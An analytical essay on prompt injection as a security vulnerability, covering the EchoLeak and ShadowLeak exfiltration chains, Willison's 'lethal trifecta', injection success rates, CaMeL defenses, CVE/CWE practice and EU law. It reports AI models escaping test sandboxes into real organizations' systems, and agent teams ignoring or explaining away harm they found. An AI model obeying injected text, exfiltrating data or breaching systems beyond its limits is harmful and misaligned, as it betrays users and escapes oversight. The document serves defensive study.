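Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which the thief used on the dental clinic's web form, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. The clinic's developer fixed the SQL injection vulnerability with a parameterized query, which sets the command before the patient's text arrives.

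Suppose the clinic replaces the form with an assistant that reads patients' emails and can search the bookings. The parameterized query still works, so a quotation mark in an email does no harm. But a thief could email the assistant, posing as the clinic's owner, and ask for a list of next week's patients. If the model treats the email as genuine, it requests the list through its search tool, and the database returns it because the request is well formed. The parameterized query doesn't prevent the email from deceiving the model.

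David C argues that a similar remedy for the model may never exist. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data, so its designers can keep the two apart, but a model processes both in the same way. Training a model to prefer instructions to data, or highlighting which text is data, only adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers who accept it may expect a complete fix.

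David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The clinic's assistant fits this description because it is allowed to read every booking, while the thief is not allowed to read any. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects a model to remain confusable and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. When a model can call tools, the designer should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to those tools. If the organization can't accept the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a model for the task.

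This argument shows that current models offer no guarantee, but not how often they will fail. Human clerks also have no built-in barrier between a manager's orders and a fraudster's letter, yet a careful clerk may fall for very few letters. Training could similarly make model failures rare. OpenAI seems to agree that there is no guarantee. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the company admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

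David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of data leaks. Companies are now adding models to most kinds of software, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they do so without planning for prompt injection.

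### EchoLeak, link by link

The attack known as EchoLeak shows how a tendency in a model can combine with ordinary features of an office system. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. The security company Aim Security discovered it and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describe the links:

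| Property of the system | How the attack used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can read email from outside the company | The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions | The text is within Copilot's reach |
| A filter for prompt injections misses some of them | The attacker writes an email that the filter lets through | The instructions stay in the text |
| The model follows instructions in text it retrieves | Copilot retrieves the email | The model acts on a stranger's request |
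| Copilot can search the company's other content | The instructions ask for more than the email itself contains | Copilot gathers confidential data |
| Copilot removes outside links from its replies, but misses one way of writing them | The instructions ask for a link in that form, with the data inside the address | The reply contains the link |
| A Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved sites fetches outside addresses | The link goes through that service | The attacker's server receives the data |

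EchoLeak could have let a stranger read a company's confidential information. Researchers call it a "zero-click" attack because the employee would not have had to click on anything.

None of the properties in the table would have been enough without the others. Companies want an assistant that can search their documents, and a service that fetches previews of web pages is harmless in most settings. The filter and the removal of outside links were safeguards with gaps. In ISO/IEC 27005's terms, those gaps were weaknesses of controls, and the model's tendency to follow retrieved instructions was a weakness of the asset.

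Aim Security's researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak chain under controlled conditions. Microsoft repaired its service and reported no known exploitation against customers. A severity score can depend on who assesses the flaw, even when the score is meant to describe the software itself. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), although both assessments describe a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network without privileges or help from a user.

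With a system like this, the absence of known exploitation is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be with an office burglary, because an attack can go unrecorded. In a demonstration of ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email with hidden instructions led the agent to find sensitive messages in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and their company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there was no sign of a campaign against the public.

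### Harm without an injection

In 2026, AI systems that could act on the world harmed several organizations, although the cause was not prompt injection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes three cases from tests of how well Claude models can attack computers. In each case, a model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by another company. It then gained unauthorized access to the real systems of an organization that had nothing to do with the test.

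Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

The route from the test environment to the internet was a vulnerability of the deployed system. In a sealed environment, the same model could have made the same attempts without reaching anyone's computers. For the three organizations, the agent was the risk source, and the vulnerabilities were whatever weaknesses in their own systems let it in. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of its tests, so the number of known cases depends partly on how thoroughly companies look for them.

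### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Willison's 2025 analysis explains which combinations of features let an attacker steal data through prompt injection. The attack needs an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a firm considers four versions of its mail agent:

| Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out | What a hostile email can achieve |
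|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | It can spoil a summary, but the data stay in the firm |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, because the agent never reads it |
| No | Yes | Yes | It can make the agent send out text, but nothing secret |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It can make the agent send the firm's secrets to a stranger |

Every row uses the same model, with the same tendency to follow instructions. The first three versions each lack a different condition for data theft, while the fourth meets them all. An engineer who inspected the components one at a time would find nothing that distinguished the fourth version, because the vulnerability is a property of the deployed system as a whole.

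Users often create the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. A tool that reads a customer database and a tool that opens web pages may each be safe alone. An employee who installs both creates all three conditions, because opening a web page can also send information out in the address. Neither supplier has made a mistake, and each may be unaware that the other's tool is installed.

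Sometimes a single tool is enough to create this kind of vulnerability. Willison describes an MCP tool for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The tool could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes. An email tool is similar because it can read private messages, receive text from strangers and send replies.

The exit is the hardest condition to recognize. A tool can leak data whenever it makes a web request, even to load an image, and a link in a reply can leak data if the user clicks it. According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the exit. That stops the theft, but the model still follows the stranger's instructions, so any new tool that opens an exit makes the attack possible again.

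Willison's three conditions describe data theft, so they don't cover every harmful injection. The fraudster who asked the mail agent for $9,000 did not need any private data. An agent that can pay invoices or delete files is dangerous as soon as it reads a stranger's text, even if it can't reveal secrets. A firm that uses the three conditions as a checklist should also ask what else the agent's tools can do.

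### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

AI developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The results below are for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026, and The Decoder reported the rest. Gray Swan, a security company, designed the test in the last four rows.

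| Model | Conditions | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
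| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 had both the best and the worst results in the table because an agent that operates a computer through its screen encounters far more untrusted material than one in a restricted coding environment. A buyer who saw only the first row could not have predicted the result in the second.

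The figures for the graphical interface also show that attempts were not equally likely to succeed. If each had a 17.8% chance, an attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts, not 200. Some of the test situations must have been much harder to attack than others, and a company can't tell from an average whether its own agent is closer to the harder or the easier ones.

Newer models did much better on tests of this type. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. If those scenarios were a random sample of what such agents meet, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic also ran attacks that adapt to the model's responses, in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for the generation that includes Fable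 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the model is very robust, but if it is the share of single attempts that worked, and all attempts are equally likely to work, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed in more than half of the scenarios.

Progress has also been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, but that its scores for coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a clearer step backward. Opus 5.5, from September, was better than its predecessor at resisting instructions in web pages and tools, but worse at resisting those in text that employees pasted into the chat. Instructions in pasted text are presumably harder to resist because they arrive as part of the user's own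 message.

OpenAI's results also depend on how the text arrives. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's October tests but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. The indirect attacks were therefore almost 300 times as likely to succeed. Only the indirect figure is of much use for assessing an agent that reads a company's mail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had described the same pattern for an earlier model in August.

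Developers choose the attacks in their own tests, so outside tests are a useful check. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public indirect prompt injection competition. The organizers included staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, along with the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The competition was independent of any single developer, but not of developers as a group.

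The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, to see whether an attacker can steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. In its *FrontierBreach* (November 2026), attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for failures, just as developers have a reason to report few. Still, a single successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable, and failed attacks, however many, cannot prove it immune.

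Even a low success rate can be too high when an attacker has many targets. If an attack works against 2% of similar agents and the attacker writes to 1,000 companies, about 20 of them lose data. Willison made this point about commercial filters that supposedly stop 95% of attacks, which he called "very much a failing grade" in web security.

### Training and filters or a safer design

Developers can try to make a model follow hostile text less often, which in ISO's terms changes the likelihood of an event. They can also limit what happens when the model does follow it, which mainly changes the event's consequences.

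Training is the more convenient approach. It protects everyone who uses the model, including people who connect tools the developer has never heard of, and it requires no changes to the systems around it. The fall in attack success rates during 2026 suggests it works, though system cards don't always separate the effect of training from that of other safeguards. However, each new model needs to be tested again for every route by which text can arrive, as the case of pasted text in Opus 5.5 showed.

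Filters look for hostile text before the model reads it, but an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. David C therefore warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter, and in Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, safeguards only reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Other measures can help a little. David C mentions Microsoft's finding that marking untrusted text as data makes injection harder, and recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries before an attack works.

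CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known attempt at the second approach. Researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the sales report to the address in Dana's latest email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a system that builds on CaMeL, the work goes as follows:

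1. A privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: find Dana's latest email, extract the address, send the report there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, carries out the plan and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model reads Dana's email and extracts the address. It has no tools and can't send instructions to the privileged model.
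4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

A fraudster who plants instructions in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finished the plan without reading the email. They can still make the quarantined model extract the wrong address. Willison's earlier design would then send the report to the fraudster. In CaMeL, the label on the report shows that only employees may read it, and the policy blocks the call because the address belongs to an outsider.

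*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. CaMeL doesn't change the model, so it also works with a commercial model whose weights the company can't inspect.

The design also has drawbacks. Someone has to write and update the policies, and overly strict policies block legitimate work. Every task that involves outside text needs two models and an interpreter. The plan has to be complete before the system reads the email, so the design doesn't suit an employee who writes, "Please do what she asks." *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make the plans difficult to check in advance, and proposes a stricter language. CaMeL also doesn't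 ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate. If the employee asks for a summary of a hostile web page, the summary may be false, and policies on tool calls can't prevent the employee from believing it.

Companies can also isolate an agent from most of the network, but this is cruder than CaMeL, which checks each message separately. An isolated agent allowed to send email can still be tricked into mailing out secrets, because the restriction applies to the email tool as a whole.

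David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to make payments from the firm's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's letter can't make any either. The rule would have stopped the $9,000 transfer, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine invoices, since most of those come from outside the firm too. The agent could still prepare each payment for a clerk to approve, though this would save less time than the firm had hoped.

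The better approach depends on what the agent can do. If it only summarizes public web pages, training is probably enough, because a failure would do little harm. If it reads mail from strangers and controls money, a failure rate of 2% is too high, and the firm should restrict what the agent can do even if the next model is more robust. An employee who connects several tools at home usually can't install a system like CaMeL, so Willison advises against combining the three conditions.

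### When nobody in a team is responsible

A group of agents can also have a vulnerability that none of its members has alone, even without an attacker. Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents. Earlier research had found that teams of agents behaved less safely than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why by comparing teams with single agents that used the same model.

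In their main experiment, the agents wrote software that decides whether to treat intensive care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the first goal required catching at least 27 cases. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even with no unnecessary treatment, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

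Srinivasan and colleagues tested two arrangements of agents for building software, using five Claude models and running each arrangement about 30 times per model. In one, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder agent, and the coders could not message one another. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught.

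| Model | Team's safety score compared with the single agent's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

For the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the gap is 16 to 17 more missed cases among the 28. But capability did not generally predict the gap. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't judge how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

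Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for when bystanders don't help because they expect someone else to. Each coder kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Staying within an assigned task is usually sensible, because an agent that changes other agents' work without permission can also cause harm.

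To measure this, another Claude model read the records of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Controlling statistically for these three behaviors reduced the gap to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. That model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation fitted the news task less well, since the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap there only for Opus 4.7.

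The researchers had agents review each other's work, added a group chat and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, but none of these measures reliably helped. Making one coder responsible, with authority to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the team's average safety score by 26 points. Having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, apparently by making each coder more cautious. Together, the two measures raised it by 32 points and improved the worst runs. In the news task, the combination brought every model to within a few points of a single agent's score except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

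The study uses the single agent's choice as the standard, but that choice isn't necessarily right. Safety and cost conflict in these tasks, so a team with a low safety score has usually kept closer to its budget. The missed cases would rightly alarm a hospital, but in a less dangerous task, the same result might only mean that the team took the budget more seriously. The researchers also tested only Claude models and deliberately chose tasks with goals that no one could meet.

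In another task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients. Some requests were harmless, such as reducing waste at a car plant, while others were unethical, such as getting around sanctions. An AI judge scored the proposals for ethics. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, and the gap was smaller for most of the other models. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside its chain of command raised the Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's.

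## When an AI weakness counts as a vulnerability in registers and law

The public register of software vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, not in the model inside it. Whether the model's own tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email should count as a vulnerability matters because security teams use register entries to decide what to repair, and European law imposes duties concerning vulnerabilities.

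### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities in software registers

Security specialists list types of error separately from flaws in particular products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, lists the types, which it calls weaknesses. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 of them, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register lists the flaws in particular products. Pasting a user's text into a database query is a weakness. If a company sold the dental clinic's booking program to a hundred clinics, the faulty line in it would be a vulnerability, and one CVE number would cover all hundred copies.

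The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that occur in a particular product and that someone could use to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition then adds, after a semicolon, CERT/CC's wording about conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy, but doesn't specify whether a flaw must meet both parts or only one.

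Authorized organizations, often the makers of the products, assign the numbers. They should assign one if they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is public or soon will be, and the product is within their area of responsibility. The entry must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, but a fix doesn't have to exist. If a maker refuses to number a flaw that is already public, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher-level organization reviews the case. An organization that can't reach a clear decision should assign the number anyway, so people have a common name for the problem.

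The rules set no special conditions for AI, and they forbid organizations to decide whether something is a vulnerability solely on the basis that a product uses AI. But some of the general rules are hard to apply to AI. Under one of them, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. An email that gets past a filter for prompt injections might fall under this exception, since no such filter catches everything.

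Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product. Each product that uses the other one insecurely gets its own number, unless there is no secure way to use it, in which case they all share a single number. Someone who thinks strict permissions make a language model safe to use would therefore number each careless application separately, while someone who thinks no application can use the model securely could argue for a single number.

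The CVE Program's rules also allow a change in the world to create a new vulnerability. One of their examples is an advance in computing power that makes an existing encryption method insecure. An old RSA key can therefore become vulnerable without changing, which puts the program closer to McKitrick's view than to Lewis's.

### Entries written for language models

In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* listed four entries, three of them about generative models:

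| Entry | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product doesn't detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool its recognition system | A content filter accepts a slightly altered banned picture |
| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | A website runs code from a model without inspecting it |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions | A mail agent obeys a fraudster's letter |
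| CWE-1434 | The product runs a generative model with unsafe settings | A very high temperature makes a medical assistant's answers erratic |

MITRE admits that it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. "Prompt injection", for instance, refers to an attack rather than the weakness that allows it. MITRE adds that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from ordinary software errors.

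CWE-1427 is titled *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Its description, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security incident response center, says that a large language model (LLM) often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. The word "improper" nevertheless suggests that a proper method exists, as it does for database queries. According to the entry, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may also need a different CWE number, so CWE-1427 may not cover indirect prompt injection, the attack that most worries companies whose agents read mail.

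CIRCL's database linked 32 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427 in early December 2026. At least one link looks like a mistake, because it concerns an IBM operating system and the description doesn't mention a language model. The table shows three records from CIRCL and one, for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, from the public database GCVE:

| Product | What crafted text could do | Affected copies |
|---|---|---|
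| GitLab, a platform for storing code | Steal the contents of a private discussion | Versions from 16.0 until the repairs in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| REMS, a monitoring tool | Reveal the assistant's hidden instructions | Versions up to 1.0.0 |
| Strands Agents Tools | Run code without a person's consent | Versions before 0.8.5 |
| Kiro Web, Amazon's online programming tool | Run commands in a customer's workspace | The service from May 18 to October 30, 2026, with certain models |

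The REMS record counts revealing the standing instructions as a vulnerability, even though it mentions no secrets in them, because the instructions could help someone write better attacks. This settles the earlier question about the two chatbots with identical software. The record rates the flaw as medium.

The Kiro Web flaw was exploitable only when the agent ran particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. The danger therefore came from combining Kiro Web with one of these models, although the entry lists only Kiro Web as the affected product. Listing it this way was practical because Amazon could repair Kiro Web without changing anyone's model. But someone who used one of those models in another product would have no reason to look up Kiro Web.

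### What the AI Vulnerability Database records

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a much wider range of problems. It had more than 1,500 entries in July 2026, according to the updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024). AVID draws on research papers and news reports, and links to CVE where the two overlap. Its entries include malicious software that an AI product depended on and a malware detector that attackers could bypass.

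Golpayegani and colleagues describe AVID's categories as security, ethics and performance. A hiring model that rates women lower than equally qualified men therefore belongs in AVID, but it would be hard to fit into CVE because nobody has broken into anything. AVID's broad scope suits ISO's definition of vulnerability, which requires neither an attacker nor a breach of security, but it also prevents a security team from treating the whole database as a list of flaws to repair.

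Bieringer and colleagues propose keeping vulnerabilities and incidents in separate but linked records, since one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. They regard unethical uses of AI as fundamentally different from security incidents because there is no attacker, so their proposal is narrower than AVID.

### How developers handle reports

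AI developers decide separately which reports get CVE numbers and which they pay for. The CVE policy that OpenAI (2025) published in November excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other unwanted model behavior, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve numbers for problems on its own servers. It mainly numbers flaws in software it distributes, where customers may have to install a fix. Amazon, by contrast, numbered a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted service, even though customers didn't need to do anything.

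OpenAI pays for some of the reports that its CVE policy excludes. Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a researcher can report an injection that makes a user's agent leak data or take a harmful action. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* explains that this program is for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

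Google announced a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues because Google considers them content problems, though it still wants them reported. But the qualifying flaws listed in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an injection that unlocks a door. The reports are compatible if Google excludes injections that only change what a model writes and rewards those that cause a harmful action.

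| Report | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak makes the model rude | No reward | No reward |
| A jailbreak gets dangerous biological advice | Separate programs by invitation or application | Outside the AI reward program |
| An injection only spoils a summary | No reward unless it causes harm | Apparently no reward |
| An injection sends a user's private mail to an attacker | Reward if it works at least half the time | Reward |

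OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a reward for a single jailbreak that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Otherwise, OpenAI considers jailbreaks only if they could cause real harm. A further test for flaws outside the listed categories is whether there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

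Both companies judge a report largely by its consequences, which is a sensible way to decide how to spend a budget but a poor way to decide whether a vulnerability exists. Under OpenAI's 50% threshold, for example, an injection that works 40% of the time wouldn't qualify, although an attacker who sent it widely could hijack many agents. What gets counted as a vulnerability can also depend on a company's reporting channels. In a table that it has since updated, Google (2023) excluded output that seemed to be under copyright from its reward program because it had another channel for such complaints.

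### Whether model behavior belongs in the register

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against assigning CVE identifiers to model behavior. NVIDIA argues that a model that memorizes text or misreads an altered picture is still computing an output from an input, as it was built to do. Because every model is susceptible to such attacks, an entry for one model would add nothing to what is already known. NVIDIA places the repairable flaw in the surrounding application, which may let strangers send unlimited queries or fail to filter the model's replies.

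NVIDIA makes an exception for models in which a saboteur has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The weights are then a particular compromised file, and a CVE number could warn people not to use it. Even so, NVIDIA thinks checking where the data and weights came from is often a better remedy.

The CVE Program's specialists seem to agree at least partly. The October 1 minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide to assigning CVE IDs to flaws in AI products. The working group that wrote the guide emphasized that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

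Large differences between models weaken NVIDIA's argument that all models share these properties. The 2026 prompt injection tests showed that attacks succeed far more often on some models than on others, and the Kiro Web record names particular models that made an attack possible. A customer choosing between two models would benefit from knowing that one is unusually easy to hijack.

It is also debatable whether a jailbroken model is working as designed. A database that returns every record matching a query does what its designers wanted, but a jailbreak defeats part of a model's design if the developer trained it to refuse requests for help making weapons. It is harder to decide whether a rule about what a model may write is a "security policy" under the CVE definition. There is a good case for counting a ban on helping people make weapons, but not for counting a ban on swearing.

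NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, where the flaw is in the application, not the database. But the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for language models, as David C argued, so fixing the application can only limit the damage. If someone runs an open-weight model without safeguards, there may be no application to fix.

Jailbreaks are also hard to number usefully because developers have no single fix for them. A model trained to refuse one wording may still accept another. The CVE rules don't require a fix, but they do require organizations to count flaws separately if they can be fixed separately. An organization that can't tell whether two flaws have separate fixes is supposed to give them one number. A thousand jailbreaks for a model could therefore share a single entry, and customers would learn little from it except that the model can be jailbroken. This seems to me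 the best argument against numbering jailbreaks.

The lack of an affected version is less of an obstacle. A hosted model can change without notice, but a record can give dates instead, as Amazon's does, and a downloaded model is a file that stays the same. Variation in results between runs need not rule out an entry either, since the register includes ordinary software flaws that can be exploited only when two operations coincide. An entry for a model would need to state how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded.

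Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that AI flaws take longer to get from discovery to fix when they have no identifiers. Zafran sells security products, but the point is reasonable. Without an identifier, two teams may not realize they have found the same weakness, and a customer can't easily ask a supplier about it. This supports giving AI flaws some kind of identifier, though not necessarily a CVE number. An application that lets an email with injected instructions steal data already fits the CVE register. A model that can be jailbroken with many different wordings would fit better in a register like AVID, in an entry that gives the model's exact version and test results.

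### Three grades in the Cyber Resilience Act

Requesting a CVE number is optional for a company, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets mandatory security requirements for "products with digital elements", such as phones, apps and smart locks. The act distinguishes three grades of vulnerability.

Suppose a smart lock comes with an AI assistant that reads the owner's calendar and can open the door. A burglar sends the owner a calendar invitation containing an instruction to unlock the door at noon.

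| Grade | What the Act requires for it | The smart lock | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit | The assistant tends to obey instructions in invitations | Document it and deal with it |
| Exploitable vulnerability | An adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions | In ordinary use, strangers can send invitations and no one has to confirm the unlocking | Don't sell products that are known to have it |
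| Actively exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission | A burglar has opened someone's door this way | Report it |

The grades roughly separate a property, its circumstances and an event. The assistant's tendency is a property of the product, but whether a burglar could use it also depends on who can send invitations and what other safeguards exist. SAFECode, a software industry group, advises manufacturers to check whether the flawed function is reachable in the deployed product and whether other controls prevent exploitation. It adds that a CVE listing alone doesn't show whether the flaw can be exploited in that product.

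A vulnerability reaches the top grade, "actively exploited", only after someone has exploited it without the owner's permission, so the grade can change while the product stays the same. If a burglar in Oslo uses a vulnerability to open one lock, the same vulnerability in an identical lock in Lisbon also becomes "actively exploited", though nobody has touched that lock. A researcher who opens their own door to demonstrate the attack doesn't change the grade, because the owner has given permission.

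The reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026, and most of the Act's other requirements will apply from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must notify a designated national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. Further notices are due at 72 hours and after a remedy, according to the guide *Actively exploited vulnerability*. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. Anyone may report other vulnerabilities voluntarily, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

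*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the top grade with the US government's catalog of "known exploited vulnerabilities". The American catalog includes only flaws that have a CVE number, whereas the European reporting duty applies with or without one. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty by classifying an injection as a safety issue. But the duty begins only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, and attacks on agents may leave few traces, so a company that keeps poor records could have fewer vulnerabilities to report.

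AI companies may find it harder to meet the requirement to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If no one can fully remove the assistant's tendency to obey invitations, the lock's manufacturer will have to change the circumstances in which the assistant operates, for example by making the owner confirm every unlocking. The tendency would still be a vulnerability, but it would no longer be exploitable in this way.

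The Act covers only some AI systems. It covers a product's remote data processing if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it and the product needs it for one of its functions. It excludes websites that don't support a covered product. A chatbot available only on a website may therefore fall outside the Act, while the Act could cover the server behind a phone app that uses the same model.

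### Two kinds of vulnerability in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "vulnerability" for weaknesses in both AI systems and people. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behavior by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws" among the problems that developers may have to guard against. Some of the properties that NVIDIA wants to keep out of the CVE register are therefore AI vulnerabilities under the law.

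Article 15 fairly clearly covers a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. It covers jailbreaks less clearly, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually an authorized user.

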